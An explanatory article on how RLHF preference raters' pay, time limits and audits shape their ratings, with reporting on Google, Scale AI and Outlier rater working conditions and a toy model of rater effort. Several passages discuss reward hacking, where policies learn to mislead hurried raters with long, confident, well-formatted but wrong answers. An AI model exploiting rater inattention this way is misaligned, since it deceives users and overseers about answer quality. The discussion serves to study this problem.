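# How rater pay and speed targets affect what AI models can get away with

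## What does a preference rater do, and how does a rating train a model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce answers that people prefer. Much of the feedback comes from preference raters, who are paid to read a prompt (a question or request to a model) and two or more model-written answers, then say which answer is better. Each of these tasks is called a comparison. A developer collects tens of thousands of comparisons, uses them to build a second model that predicts which answer raters would choose, and then trains the original model to write answers that score well with this second model.

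Some rater contracts pay a fixed sum for each comparison, others pay an hourly wage, and some allow only a few minutes per task. Checking whether an answer is true usually takes longer than noticing surface cues, such as length, neat formatting or a confident tone. A rater in a hurry may judge by these cues, and a model trained on that rater's choices may then learn to produce them.

Developers also train models on signals other than human comparisons. In mathematics and competitive programming, a computer can often check the answer, and developers train on those checks directly. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that no such check exists for the pacing of a story. Some developers use AI models as raters. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the balance between human and AI ratings behind the latest models as unknown.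 It adds that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Much of the public detail about rating work therefore comes from a few research projects whose staff chose to describe it.

### One comparison, from the rater's side

HelpSteer3-Preference, one of the better documented cases, is a public set of just over 40,000 comparisons that the chip company NVIDIA commissioned from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. The rater sees a conversation that ends in a user's request, and two answers from different models. Under the guidelines, the rater first sets aside unsuitable tasks, such as requests for medical advice, then scores each answer on five scales: correctness, clarity, complexity of language, wordiness and overall helpfulness. Some scales also have checkboxes, such as "Contains incorrect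 information". The rater must justify each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words.

The rater then compares the two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero for a tie, and explains the choice in a sentence or two. Raters may use a search engine to check facts, but they may not use a chatbot.

The average conversation in the set ran to about 2,600 characters before the answers began, and the average answer to about 1,700. To compare two answers, a rater therefore had about 6,000 characters to read, or roughly a thousand words of English, before opening any search results.

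Other projects have asked raters to do less writing and more ranking. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3 with a team of about 40 contractors. To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI had each contractor rank between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of nine answers can add 36 pairwise comparisons to the training data, all based on the same reading.

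In an invented example, a rater compares two answers to a prompt asking when the Suez Canal opened. One answer correctly gives the date, 17 November 1869, in a single sentence. The other fills three paragraphs under tidy headings, describes ten years of digging under Ferdinand de Lesseps, and confidently gives the wrong date, 17 November 1867.

A rater who looks up the date chooses the short answer, but one who skims may not notice that the years differ. A skimming rater who does notice cannot tell from the two answers alone which year is right. Either way, the skimming rater chooses the long answer because it seems to be written by someone who knows the subject. Requiring raters to give reasons does little to prevent this, because they can truthfully say that the long answer is "more detailed and better organised".

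Neither rater has certified an answer as correct. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen. If both answers had given the wrong year, each rater would still have chosen one.

### From choices to a reward model

Before training, developers filter and combine the ratings. NVIDIA collected three to five independent ratings for each pair, kept the three that agreed most closely, threw out pairs on which even those three were far apart, and averaged the three ratings for each remaining pair. Wang and colleagues reported very high agreement among raters, 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and credited it to this filtering, strict recruitment and quality control.

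The filter removes careless outliers, but it can also remove careful ones. Suppose five people rate the canal answers, and three skim while two look up the date. If the three skimmers give similar scores, the filter keeps their ratings and drops the other two, and the dataset records a clear win for 1867. Raters who share a shortcut will also agree with each other, so high agreement doesn't show that they judged carefully.

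The reward model is the model that learns from these choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward, written r. During training, the developer shows it pairs in which raters have chosen one answer and rejected the other, and adjusts it to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The expression inside the logarithm is the reward model's estimate of how likely the rater was to choose as they did. If the two answers have equal rewards, the estimate is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer's reward is 2 points higher, the estimate is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it is 2 points lower, the estimate is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Each adjustment raises the reward of the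 chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the adjustment is larger when the estimate was lower.

The formula uses only the difference between rewards. Lambert notes that even when raters use a finely graded scale, developers commonly reduce their ratings to a simple choice before training, so the strength of the preference is usually lost too. The loss also does not include how long the rater took or why they made their choice.

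When raters disagree, the size of the reward difference depends on how their votes split. If a share q of them choose the long answer, the average loss is lowest when σ of the difference equals q, which puts the long answer ahead by log(q / (1 − q)). Suppose ten people rate the canal pair, and three check the date and choose the short answer. If the other seven choose at random, the short answer gets 6.5 votes on average and its reward ends up 0.62 higher, so the carelessness shrinks its lead but doesn't reverse it. If the other seven all choose the long answer because it is longer and sounds more confident, it leads by 0.85, and the reward model learns to prefer the wrong date. Developers seldom buy ten ratings of one pair, but similar pairs recur throughout a large dataset, so a habit that raters share has the same effect across those pairs.

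Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The raters agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. So a reward model agreed with raters almost as often as another rater of the same kind would, and its accuracy about what is true was limited by the choices it learned from.

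The developer then trains the model it wants to improve, called the policy during this stage. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from where it started. Raters have no part in this loop, and the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it had no human labels. Afterwards, the developer can send the new policy's answers to raters and repeat the cycle.

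### Quality, rating and prediction

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities. Much confusion about RLHF comes from mixing them up.

True quality is what the developer wants from an answer, such as a correct date or a program that works. Wen and colleagues note that establishing it typically takes several experts working without a time limit, which costs too much to do at scale. The human rating is what developers collect in practice, typically from individuals who are short of time. The predicted rating is the reward model's output, a low-cost automatic imitation of the human rating. The policy trains only on the predicted rating. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) restates the standard account, in which true quality never appears in training.

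Exploitability is how far a policy can raise its human or predicted ratings without raising the true quality of its answers. For example, if a policy gets as many dates wrong as before but raters approve more of its answers because it added headings and background, the entire increase in approval is exploitation. An increase that came from learning to give correct dates would not be exploitation.

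A policy can exploit two gaps. The first is between the reward model's score and the human rating, where the policy may find answers that the reward model scores highly but any rater would reject on sight. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured something close to this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treating the shortfall between predicted and actual reward as a sign of how far the policy had exploited the reward model. However, their "actual" reward came from a larger reward model standing in for people, so the study did not test rater attention. The second gap is between the human rating and true quality, where raters approve a bad answer. Wen and colleagues regard this as more harmful, because people can refuse a bad output only if they recognise it.

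Pay and speed targets mainly affect the gap between human ratings and true quality, and collecting more comparisons would not obviously close it. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both found that policies do better when the reward model is trained on more comparisons. But in both studies, the simulated rater either always picked the truly better answer or made random mistakes, mostly on close calls. Neither study simulated raters who are all biased the same way by the same cue. More comparisons from the seven skimmers would train the reward model to predict skimmers' choices more accurately.

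### The terms of the work

AI developers often get raters through a vendor, a company that recruits, pays and supervises them on the developer's behalf, as Scale AI and Translated did for NVIDIA. Lambert writes that the developer and vendor usually agree on detailed written instructions, and the vendor then delivers comparisons in weekly batches, typically over six weeks.

The choice of vendor may affect the data. In HelpSteer3, Scale AI's raters mostly gave firm verdicts for one answer or the other, while Translated's raters clustered near a tie. Wang and colleagues offer two unconfirmed explanations. Scale AI might train its raters, openly or tacitly, to judge more strongly, or Translated's raters might have had easier prompts on which the models differed less.

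Several terms recur in these contracts. A piece rate is a fixed payment for each completed comparison, however long it takes. Hourly pay depends only on time worked. A time cap limits how long a rater may spend on one comparison, or how much of that time is paid. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage. A throughput quota is a required number of comparisons per hour or day. An accuracy bonus is extra money for a correct judgment; in the same experiment, a correct verdict earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50. A gold question is a comparison with a known answer that the vendor or developer mixes in with the others to check the rater.

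One contract can combine several of these, so raters paid by the hour may still have to meet a speed requirement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues paid raters by the hour regardless of how many comparisons they finished, but kept only those who met minimum standards for speed and for agreement with the researchers.

The suspicion is that rater pay affects a model's behavior through a chain of steps. The contract determines what a rater loses by spending an extra minute checking, and so how long the rater reads. A rater who reads for less time relies more on surface cues. The reward model, fitted to those choices, gives higher scores to answers with the cues, and the policy learns to produce them whether or not its answers have improved. Any of these steps could fail. Raters might read just as carefully on a piece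 rate, or read quickly and still judge well. No published experiment appears to have tested the whole chain by changing raters' pay and then training a model on their comparisons, so the evidence for each step has to come from separate studies.

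## How are raters paid, timed and managed?

AI developers often do not employ the people whose judgments they train on. The developer contracts with a vendor, which may subcontract to staffing firms, and any of these companies may set the rater's pay and deadlines. The companies publish little about these terms, and many raters work under nondisclosure agreements. Most of what the public knows comes from workers who spoke to reporters or a union, leaked documents, and companies' short responses. This evidence leans toward complaints because satisfied raters have little reason to contact a journalist.

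The broadest survey of American raters leans the same way. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which organizes staff and contractors at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so the sample isn't random, and it mixes preference raters with search raters, content moderators and writers. The survey's percentages are better evidence that a practice exists than of how common it is.

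### From the developer to the rater

The fullest record concerns Google. One of its vendors is GlobalLogic, an engineering company owned by the Japanese group Hitachi. Eidelson (2025), in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*, reports the union's figure of about 1,800 GlobalLogic employees who rate, label and help train Google's AI products. GlobalLogic also takes on raters through at least seven staffing firms, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. These firms often hire people as temps, who get no paid holidays, or as contractors, who get no paid time off even when they are sick. AWU-CWA and TechEquity raise the possibility that GlobalLogic uses several firms so that they will underbid one another.

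Google says it does not employ its raters. It told Bloomberg for Alba's *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (2023) that its suppliers decide raters' pay, hours and tasks, and in 2025 it told Eidelson that it audits suppliers against a code of conduct. However, the US National Labor Relations Board ruled that Alphabet had enough control over two other groups of contract staff, who worked on Google Help and YouTube Music, to count as their employer. Alphabet refused to bargain and, as of early 2025, was contesting the matter in federal court.

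It is also unclear who decides how fast raters must work. Google told Bloomberg that the vendor Appen handled all performance reviews of its own raters. But a worker at Digitive, one of the staffing firms that supply GlobalLogic, described a meeting where the man in charge of all rating projects for Google told raters to bring their times down or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet won the project. If that account is right, the vendor was competing for Google's business partly on speed, and Google would not have needed to set time limits itself for raters to face them.

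Scale AI hires more directly, signing up independent contractors through its website Outlier, and earlier through Remotasks, to write prompts, rank chatbot answers and correct model output. Rijo (2026) reports in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that Outlier pays them by the task. The privacy group noyb, in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), puts their number at more than 900,000, a figure for the whole platform rather than for those working in a given week. The group also lists Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic among Scale's customers.

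Those customers can leave quickly. Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, and within days OpenAI was phasing out its work with the company (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of its data and that the wind-down had already begun. Google left as well. Contractors then told Business Insider about pay cuts, less work and long unpaid onboarding sessions, according to the summary in Briefly's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*. The story relies on five current and former contractors and some internal correspondence, which is little evidence for a workforce this size.

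Respondents to the union survey worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. A few named Mercor or DataAnnotation. The survey pools pay figures across all the vendors, so it has no separate rates for the smaller ones.

### Hourly rates and unpaid hours

In 2023, contractors who reviewed answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, could earn as little as $14 an hour, several of them told Alba. Two years later, pay was about the same at Telus, another Google vendor. Kirn Gill II, a Telus rater in Missouri, earned $14 an hour when the state's minimum wage was $13.75, and said the company paid between $12 and $14. Gill's job closely resembles the comparison task. Google runs one search through two versions of its algorithm, and the rater judges the two sets of results side by side.

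In 2023, Google began building a team of better-paid specialists called "super raters", many of them writers, teachers and people with advanced degrees. Full-time super raters at GlobalLogic at first earned $28 to $32 an hour. GlobalLogic later brought in new ones through staffing firms at $18 to $22, about a third less. These figures come from a September 2025 Wired investigation, as reported in Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. One GlobalLogic employee estimated that nearly 80% of colleagues on the project were on contract, without benefits or paid leave, according to Business Standard (2025).

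In the union survey, the median wage was $15 an hour and the median paid week was 29 hours. The median wage was $14.60 for part-time employees, $21.00 for full-time employees and $20.50 for independent contractors. However, 56% of the independent contractors said they received no pay for training, compared with 10% of full-time employees. Contractors in the US also have no legal right to a minimum wage or overtime pay.

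Unpaid waiting also lowers raters' hourly pay. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they got paid for that time. A rater on the median terms earns $435 for 29 hours, or $15 an hour. Another eight unpaid hours of waiting would reduce the real rate to $11.76. Only 22 respondents had worked out their own real rate, and about 16 of them believed they had fallen below the minimum wage for some period.

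More than half of respondents also said they were not paid for time spent on tests to qualify for projects. One worker who had used several platforms, including Outlier, described passing a test and then getting no work from it.

The unpaid share may be larger outside the United States. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South who worked an average of 22.7 hours a week, with about a third of that time (7.8 hours) unpaid. Alba also mentions a January 2023 Time report that workers in Kenya earned $2 an hour to help make ChatGPT less toxic, though that job was not preference rating.

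Google once set a minimum wage for some of these workers. In an opinion piece for Fortune (2024), the secretary of the Alphabet Workers Union wrote that the company had just abandoned its minimum rate for contract staff, a decision the secretary was campaigning against.

Respondents liked working from home and choosing their hours, and many wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved. The job also suits people other employers shut out. One contractor who rates for Google had left a job on a campus after catching COVID three times, with worse lingering symptoms each time. A third of respondents had a disability. Other raters said they had made friends with colleagues, and some of Accenture's raters had health insurance in 2023.

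### The clock on Google's work

Google's raters earned an hourly wage, so they gained nothing directly by finishing more tasks, but deadlines set their pace. Documents that workers gave to Bloomberg in 2023 showed time limits as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, the average pair of answers, with the conversation before it, ran to about a thousand words. At 250 words a minute, a rater would need four minutes to read that once, without looking anything up. Google's three-minute tasks may well have involved less text.

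The raters judged an answer's helpfulness on six points, including how specific, fresh and coherent it was. They also had to make sure it contained nothing inaccurate or misleading, but under the guidelines they could rely on what they already knew or on a quick web search, and did not need to do "a rigorous fact check". In one worked example, an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines classed the error as minor for a question of that kind.

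That example complicates the case against the timer. A rater who didn't check the date for lack of time would give the same rating as one who checked it and then followed the guidelines. Some of the light checking in Google's data was therefore Google's choice, and longer deadlines alone would not have removed it.

Google told Bloomberg that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating other things, such as tone and presentation. It also said that the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and were only one of its methods for improving accuracy. The statement about direct impact could be true even if the ratings were used in RLHF, because there they train a reward model, which in turn trains the policy. The important distinction for exploitability is between ratings that trained a reward model and ratings that only measured a finished product, and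 Bloomberg did not establish which of these ratings were which.

Ed Stackhouse, a rater for Appen, wrote to Congress in May 2023 that the speed of the work could make Google's Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. He also said that an automated system flagged raters who took too long. Google denied that AI flagged workers for exceeding time targets, and Appen did not comment.

Reported limits were similar in 2025. A Digitive worker on Google projects described fact-checking all day with five minutes for each task and close monitoring of how long each one took. The difference from the three minutes in the 2023 documents doesn't show that Google relaxed its deadlines, because the two figures come from different vendors and tasks, and the later one is a single person's account.

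Vendors usually express the limit as an "average estimated time", the number of minutes a task should take. In the union survey, 69% of respondents had to meet such estimates, and more than half of those said the estimates were often too short to do the task accurately. One Digitive contractor called the estimate "the almighty driver", especially after rounds of layoffs, because nobody knew how they compared with other raters. The contractor added that raters sometimes found out what a task involved only halfway through it.

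At Telus the time estimate may also cap the pay. One rater there described being given an estimate of five minutes to review a YouTube video that could run for three hours, and said that anyone who took ten minutes would get paid for five. The rater was partly guessing at how the system worked ("I think what is going on is..."), and Telus's account is missing. If the description is right, a rater on Gill's $14 an hour would get $1.17 for that task whether it took five minutes or ten. Beyond the estimate, the contract would work like a piece rate, which gives raters less incentive to check, as the next section explains.

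Timed raters can escalate or skip a task instead of guessing. More than 60% of respondents had done so because the time estimate was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. This probably protects the data somewhat, since the tasks they skip for lack of time are likely to be the ones that need the most checking.

Until late 2024, raters for Google could skip specialized answers they lacked the expertise to judge. Google then narrowed this option and, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, encouraged raters to rate the parts they understood. A rater who cannot follow the chemistry in an answer can still see whether it is long and well organized, so the change plausibly made ratings depend more on such surface features in the subjects where errors are hardest to spot. Nobody has published a measurement of this effect.

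### Timers on Outlier

Outlier's time limits can cost a rater more pay than Telus's do. A former worker said that on some Outlier projects each task had a maximum time, for example one hour, and that a task still open at the limit expired and paid nothing. A rater who exceeded a one-hour limit would lose pay for the whole hour, whereas at Telus, by the account above, a slow rater loses pay for the extra minutes. Someone still working on such an Outlier task at the fifty-fifth minute therefore has a strong incentive to submit the answer as it stands.

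The same worker described projects where tasks were expected to take five minutes, though some involved reading an essay-length text, grading it and writing feedback. On another project, contractors had two hours to get a model to misbehave and earned nothing if it didn't. This would have tempted a tired contractor near the time limit to report a marginal failure by the model as a real one, though that is an inference, since the worker mentioned only the pressure.

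All of this is one person's testimony about several projects, and Outlier's terms vary by project.

### Instructions, reviewers and scores

The developer writes down what it wants, the vendor turns that into instructions and training, and raters use these to judge answers from models they cannot identify. The contract staff who spoke to Alba had never heard directly from Google about their AI work, and did not know where the answers they rated came from or what happened to their ratings. They could reach Google only through a comment box on each task. A rater who notices that the guidelines reward a bad kind of answer can report it there, but may never learn whether anyone read the comment.

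A fact-checker in Florida told the union's researchers that instructions often went through three or four revisions in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work. Other survey answers also suggest that raters are poorly prepared. Only 15% of respondents called their training highly effective, and 46% said that several times a week or more they got tasks they had not been trained for. Scale ran projects for Google, Meta and xAI through public Google Docs, some of which anyone with the link could edit. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google among them.

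Vendors check the work afterward, either by sampling it or by using reviewers. Telus scores its raters each week on quality-control tasks, which seem to serve the same purpose as gold questions. One Telus rater said the company did not train people for its more complicated tasks. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said raters had to be 97% accurate, measured against documents that did not cover the range of answers they had to judge. Such a score measures agreement with whoever wrote the answer key. Where the guidelines don't cover an answer, a rater who wants to keep the job does best by predicting what the reviewer will say, which may not be true.

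Reviewers also have targets to meet. A former Outlier worker with business expertise said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down one of their answers. The worker could appeal, but managers tended to discourage appeals because they took so much work, and advised people to raise their average by submitting more good work. This saves the vendor labor, but mistaken corrections stay in the developer's data, and the people best placed to notice them learn not to report them.

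Vendors get a time for every task, but a measure of accuracy only for the tasks that somebody checks. They could weight speed and accuracy however they like, but few raters know what weights they use. Only 14% of respondents said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear.

### Losing the work

Nearly a third of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. Automated systems often make the first decision. One Outlier worker lost access for three months after a notice about breaking community guidelines, got what looked like a template reply from support, and was reinstated only because a former manager stepped in. The worker concluded that an automated flag had caused the suspension. Whether or not that was true, the case showed other raters that they could be suspended without a useful explanation.

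Groups of raters have also lost work at short notice. In June 2023 Appen told six Google raters, including Stackhouse, that it had eliminated their jobs "due to business conditions". Shortly before, it had offered them bonuses to work longer hours on AI products. They complained to the National Labor Relations Board that Appen had fired them for organizing, and they were back at work before the end of the month. In February 2025 the Alphabet Workers Union filed a complaint against GlobalLogic over Ricardo Levario, a task lead on a team of super raters. The union alleged that GlobalLogic wrote a policy against discussing pay on internal forums, then fired Levario for bringing up pay. GlobalLogic did not immediately comment.

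More than 200 contractors working on Google's AI products lost their jobs in August 2025, according to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025). The workers said they had no warning, and some believed the dismissals were meant to silence protests over pay and conditions. GlobalLogic told one of them, Andrew Lauzon, that the reason was a "ramp-down" of the project. Each explanation could be true for different workers.

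Scale also cut more than 1,000 contractors by email in one day, according to The Daily Dot's *AI firm fires 1,000 contractors*. The company attributed the cut to a shift in business strategy and said it was not a layoff because no full-time employee lost a job. That is accurate under employment law, and it shows how little Scale owes contractors when a project ends.

The median respondent to the union survey had been with their employer for one year. A developer that wants careful comparisons benefits from raters who know its guidelines and have seen how models go wrong, but with tenures this short, a vendor has to keep training new people.

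### Spam in Scale's work for Google

Raters whose work goes unchecked can do worse than skim. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes what the magazine Inc. found in internal Scale documents it obtained in 2025. The documents covered Bulba Experts, a program that supplied training data for Google's AI. The program was supposed to employ experts in the relevant fields, but over eleven months between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with work labeled as spam in the documents: "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

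Two former contractors said that many contributors lacked the degrees clients had asked for, and that nobody checked. They said spammers often got paid because there were too few people to catch them, and that some who were caught came back through a VPN, a service that hides a computer's location. A former queue manager, who reviewed and approved submissions, said that Scale's allocation team once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's group.

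Supervisors' countermeasures were crude. Memos included calls to bar or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, which would have excluded honest workers too. Supervisors were also advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a program meant to detect chatbot-written text. Such detectors miss some chatbot text and flag some human writing, so the documents can't establish how much of the work came from chatbots.

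Scale called the story full of inaccuracies and said it had safeguards to catch and remove spam before clients received the work. In that reply, Scale addressed what reached Google and did not dispute that spam came in. The countermeasures in the documents are at least consistent with Scale having looked for it. How much spam got through to Google's models is unknown.

The episode is a warning about preference ratings more than a direct example. The spam that Inc. described was mostly writing, and gibberish is easy to recognize once somebody looks. Raters comparing two answers only click one of two buttons, so a careless choice looks the same as a careful one. Raters who paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its choice would do more harm than raters who click at random, because they would all make the same errors, like the skimmers in the canal example. That may be one reason NVIDIA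 barred its raters from using chatbots.

According to former contractors, Scale's contributors submitted spam because the program paid for submissions faster than it could check them, not because a timer forced them to. Neither a longer deadline nor a higher piece rate would have stopped them, and a higher rate makes spam more profitable unless checking also improves.

### Watching the screen

Scale now watches some of its contractors much more closely. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes Scale's screen-monitoring notice for Outlier, dated August 19, 2026. On the projects the notice covers, software captures the contractor's screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. The captures can include other browser tabs, notifications and personal material. Scale normally deletes still images after seven days and may keep video for 90. An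 automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases based on a single image.

The software also records time. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), Scale says it collects such data to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately. Recorded hours affect pay only when people are paid by time, so some Outlier projects presumably pay that way, although Rijo describes the platform as paying by the task.

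A screenshot every minute could show whether a rater opened a search result before choosing an answer, which would give a developer better evidence of how raters check answers than any timer. But the stated purposes of the screenshots are fraud, confidentiality and pay, so a contractor who reads badly but stays on the right page has little to fear from them.

On October 27, 2026, Vienna-based noyb filed five complaints against Scale under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands each received one, and Austria's received two. The complaints, which are separate from the question of the screen captures, concern advertising and analytics trackers on Outlier's website, repeated face and identity checks by a verification company called Persona, and requests for personal data that Scale allegedly never answered. Reuters found references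 to as many as 19 trackers in the filings it reviewed. According to the French complaint, one tracker logged cursor movements and typing.

Scale rejected the allegations the next day as "unfounded and inaccurate", and said that contributors know about its practices and consent to them. It also said that contractors opt in to the screen-recording tool and switch it on themselves. But Popular AI points out that Scale's notice gives "legitimate interests", not consent, as the legal basis for screen monitoring. This is a separate GDPR ground that requires weighing the company's needs against the worker's rights. A contractor may refuse the monitoring and stay on Outlier, but cannot start or continue paid sessions on the projects that require it.

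The complainants have asked the regulators to investigate and consider fines. None had ruled when the complaints became public, and noyb gave no date for a decision.

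## Why would a rater paid by the piece or held to a timer read less?

A rater paid by the piece earns less by reading slowly, because they complete fewer comparisons. When a rater is paid by the hour, the vendor pays for the extra reading time, but may shift some of that cost back to the rater by setting a time limit. A small model of one rater's choice compares these costs with the cost of a mistake. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has fitted them to real raters.

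Suppose a rater reads for t minutes and then chooses. The chance of choosing the better answer is

p(t) = 0.9 − 0.4 e^(−t/5)

A rater who reads nothing is right half the time, the same as someone tossing a coin. Five minutes of reading brings this to 75% and ten minutes to 85%. It never passes 90%, because some comparisons would fool anyone. Opening and submitting each comparison takes one further minute. The vendor pays a piece rate w and audits a share q of the choices. A mistake that the audit catches costs the rater an amount L, in docked pay or lost work. Hourly earnings are then

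60 [ w − qL(1 − p(t)) ] / (t + 1)

The bracket contains the fee, w, minus the expected loss from a wrong choice, qL. Dividing by the minutes spent and multiplying by 60 gives an hourly figure. Reading longer reduces qL but takes more minutes, so whether it raises the hourly figure depends on how large qL is compared with w.

Economists and computer scientists have built similar models of paid labeling. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) models online workers who are paid to choose between two labels. Each worker decides to make either a low effort, which is no burden, or a high effort, which is a burden but makes a correct label more likely.

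### Three contracts

If a vendor pays $3 a comparison, audits one choice in twenty and docks $10 for each mistake it finds, the expected penalty for a wrong choice, qL, is $0.50. A rater who doesn't read at all can submit sixty comparisons an hour, lose an average of 25 cents on each and earn $165 an hour. Reading each pair for nine minutes would raise accuracy from 50% to 83% but cut earnings to $17.50 an hour. A contract like this encourages the kind of spam that Scale AI's supervisors were trying to stop.

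If a caught mistake costs the rater $200, about thirteen hours' pay at the median wage in the union survey, the expected loss per mistake, qL, is $10. A rater who guesses then loses $5 per task on average, more than the $3 fee. The rater earns the most, $8 an hour, by reading for about nine minutes per task.

The vendor then doubles the piece rate to $6, hoping for more careful work, but leaves the audits unchanged. A rater who guesses now clears $1 a comparison, or $60 an hour, while one who reads for nine minutes per comparison clears $26 an hour. Careful raters earn much more than they did before the raise, but they would earn even more by not reading.

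| Piece rate (w) | Expected loss from a wrong choice (qL) | Hourly earnings, no reading | Hourly earnings, nine minutes' reading | Best-paid reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $0.50 | $165 | $17.50 | none |
| $3 | $10 | −$120 | $8 | about nine minutes |
| $6 | $10 | $60 | $26 | none |

The higher fee doesn't change the penalty for a mistake, but the rater gives up more earnings for each minute spent reading instead of moving on to the next item. With these numbers, reading is worthwhile only if qL is more than about 1.7 times w, or $5.20 at a $3 fee and $10.30 at a $6 fee. So a higher piece rate without stronger checks can reduce reading. If the vendor doubles both the fee and the expected penalty, the rater goes back to nine minutes and earns $16 an hour.

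Few American raters would stay for $8 an hour. To keep a rater reading for nine minutes at $15 an hour, the vendor would have to pay about $5.60 a comparison and raise qL to nearly $19.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The formula applies to a rater who always has another comparison to do, but real raters often have to wait for tasks. A rater with an empty queue earns nothing extra by finishing early, so the size of the fee doesn't affect how long it makes sense to read. If such a rater values a minute at 25 cents and qL is $10, the best reading time is about six minutes whether the fee is $3 or $6. At a qL of $0.50, it is still zero. The fee does matter if a vendor lets raters compete for a shared pool of tasks, because a rater who finishes faster gets more of them.

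If the penalty L is losing the job, L rises with the piece rate, because a better-paid job is worse to lose. Doubling the fee would then double L too, and the rater would still read for nine minutes. This is the best argument that higher pay alone could protect careful reading. It holds only if the vendor catches mistakes often enough for raters to fear dismissal, and dismisses people more for mistakes than for slowness.

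The coin toss at t = 0 is probably the least realistic part of the model. A rater who skims still sees which answer is longer and tidier, and if better answers tend to look better, skimming beats chance. Suppose skimming gets 65% of comparisons right. At a $3 fee, reading earns the rater more only when qL exceeds $7.50, up from $5.20. The more reliable a surface cue is on average, the less a rater gains by reading. But on a pair like the two Suez Canal answers, skimming does worse than chance.

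### An hourly wage

Under an hourly wage, the formula no longer includes a fee per comparison, so only the penalty depends on what the rater does. With qL at $10, a rater who reads for nine minutes loses about $10 an hour to audits. One who takes 29 minutes loses about $2, mostly because there are fewer choices to get wrong. The rater does best by taking as long as the vendor will allow, and the vendor can't easily tell 29 minutes of reading from nine minutes of reading and twenty of doing something else.

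An hourly wage removes the reward for rushing but leaves room for slacking off, a tradeoff some employers accept. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026) describes a project in which annotators looked for contradictions between peer reviews of the same scientific paper. The project paid them doctoral research assistants' hourly rates because the reviews varied so much in length and difficulty, and one pair took 30 to 40 minutes on average. A flat fee would have underpaid whoever got the long ones. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of research on annotation, criticizes flat fees in general because they leave slower or more careful annotators with very low effective wages.

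Vendors with thousands of remote workers are less trusting and tend to combine the hourly wage with a speed requirement. OpenAI used a mild version of this on its summarization project.

### Timers and quotas

How tight a time limit is depends on how fast people read. According to the education publication Education Progress, Marc Brysbaert's 2019 meta-analysis of 190 studies found that most adults read English non-fiction silently at 175 to 300 words a minute, with an average of 238. *A Lingering Question Addressed*, a journal article on reading and listening rates, gives an average of 240 to 260 in its abstract.

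A rater comparing two 600-word answers to a 100-word prompt has 1,300 words to read. The average reader, at 240 words a minute, needs almost five and a half minutes to read them once. A reader at the slow end of the usual range needs nearly seven and a half, and one at the fast end needs more than four. These times don't include looking anything up or going back to the first answer after finishing the second. In three minutes, the average reader gets through the prompt, the first answer and about twenty words of the second.

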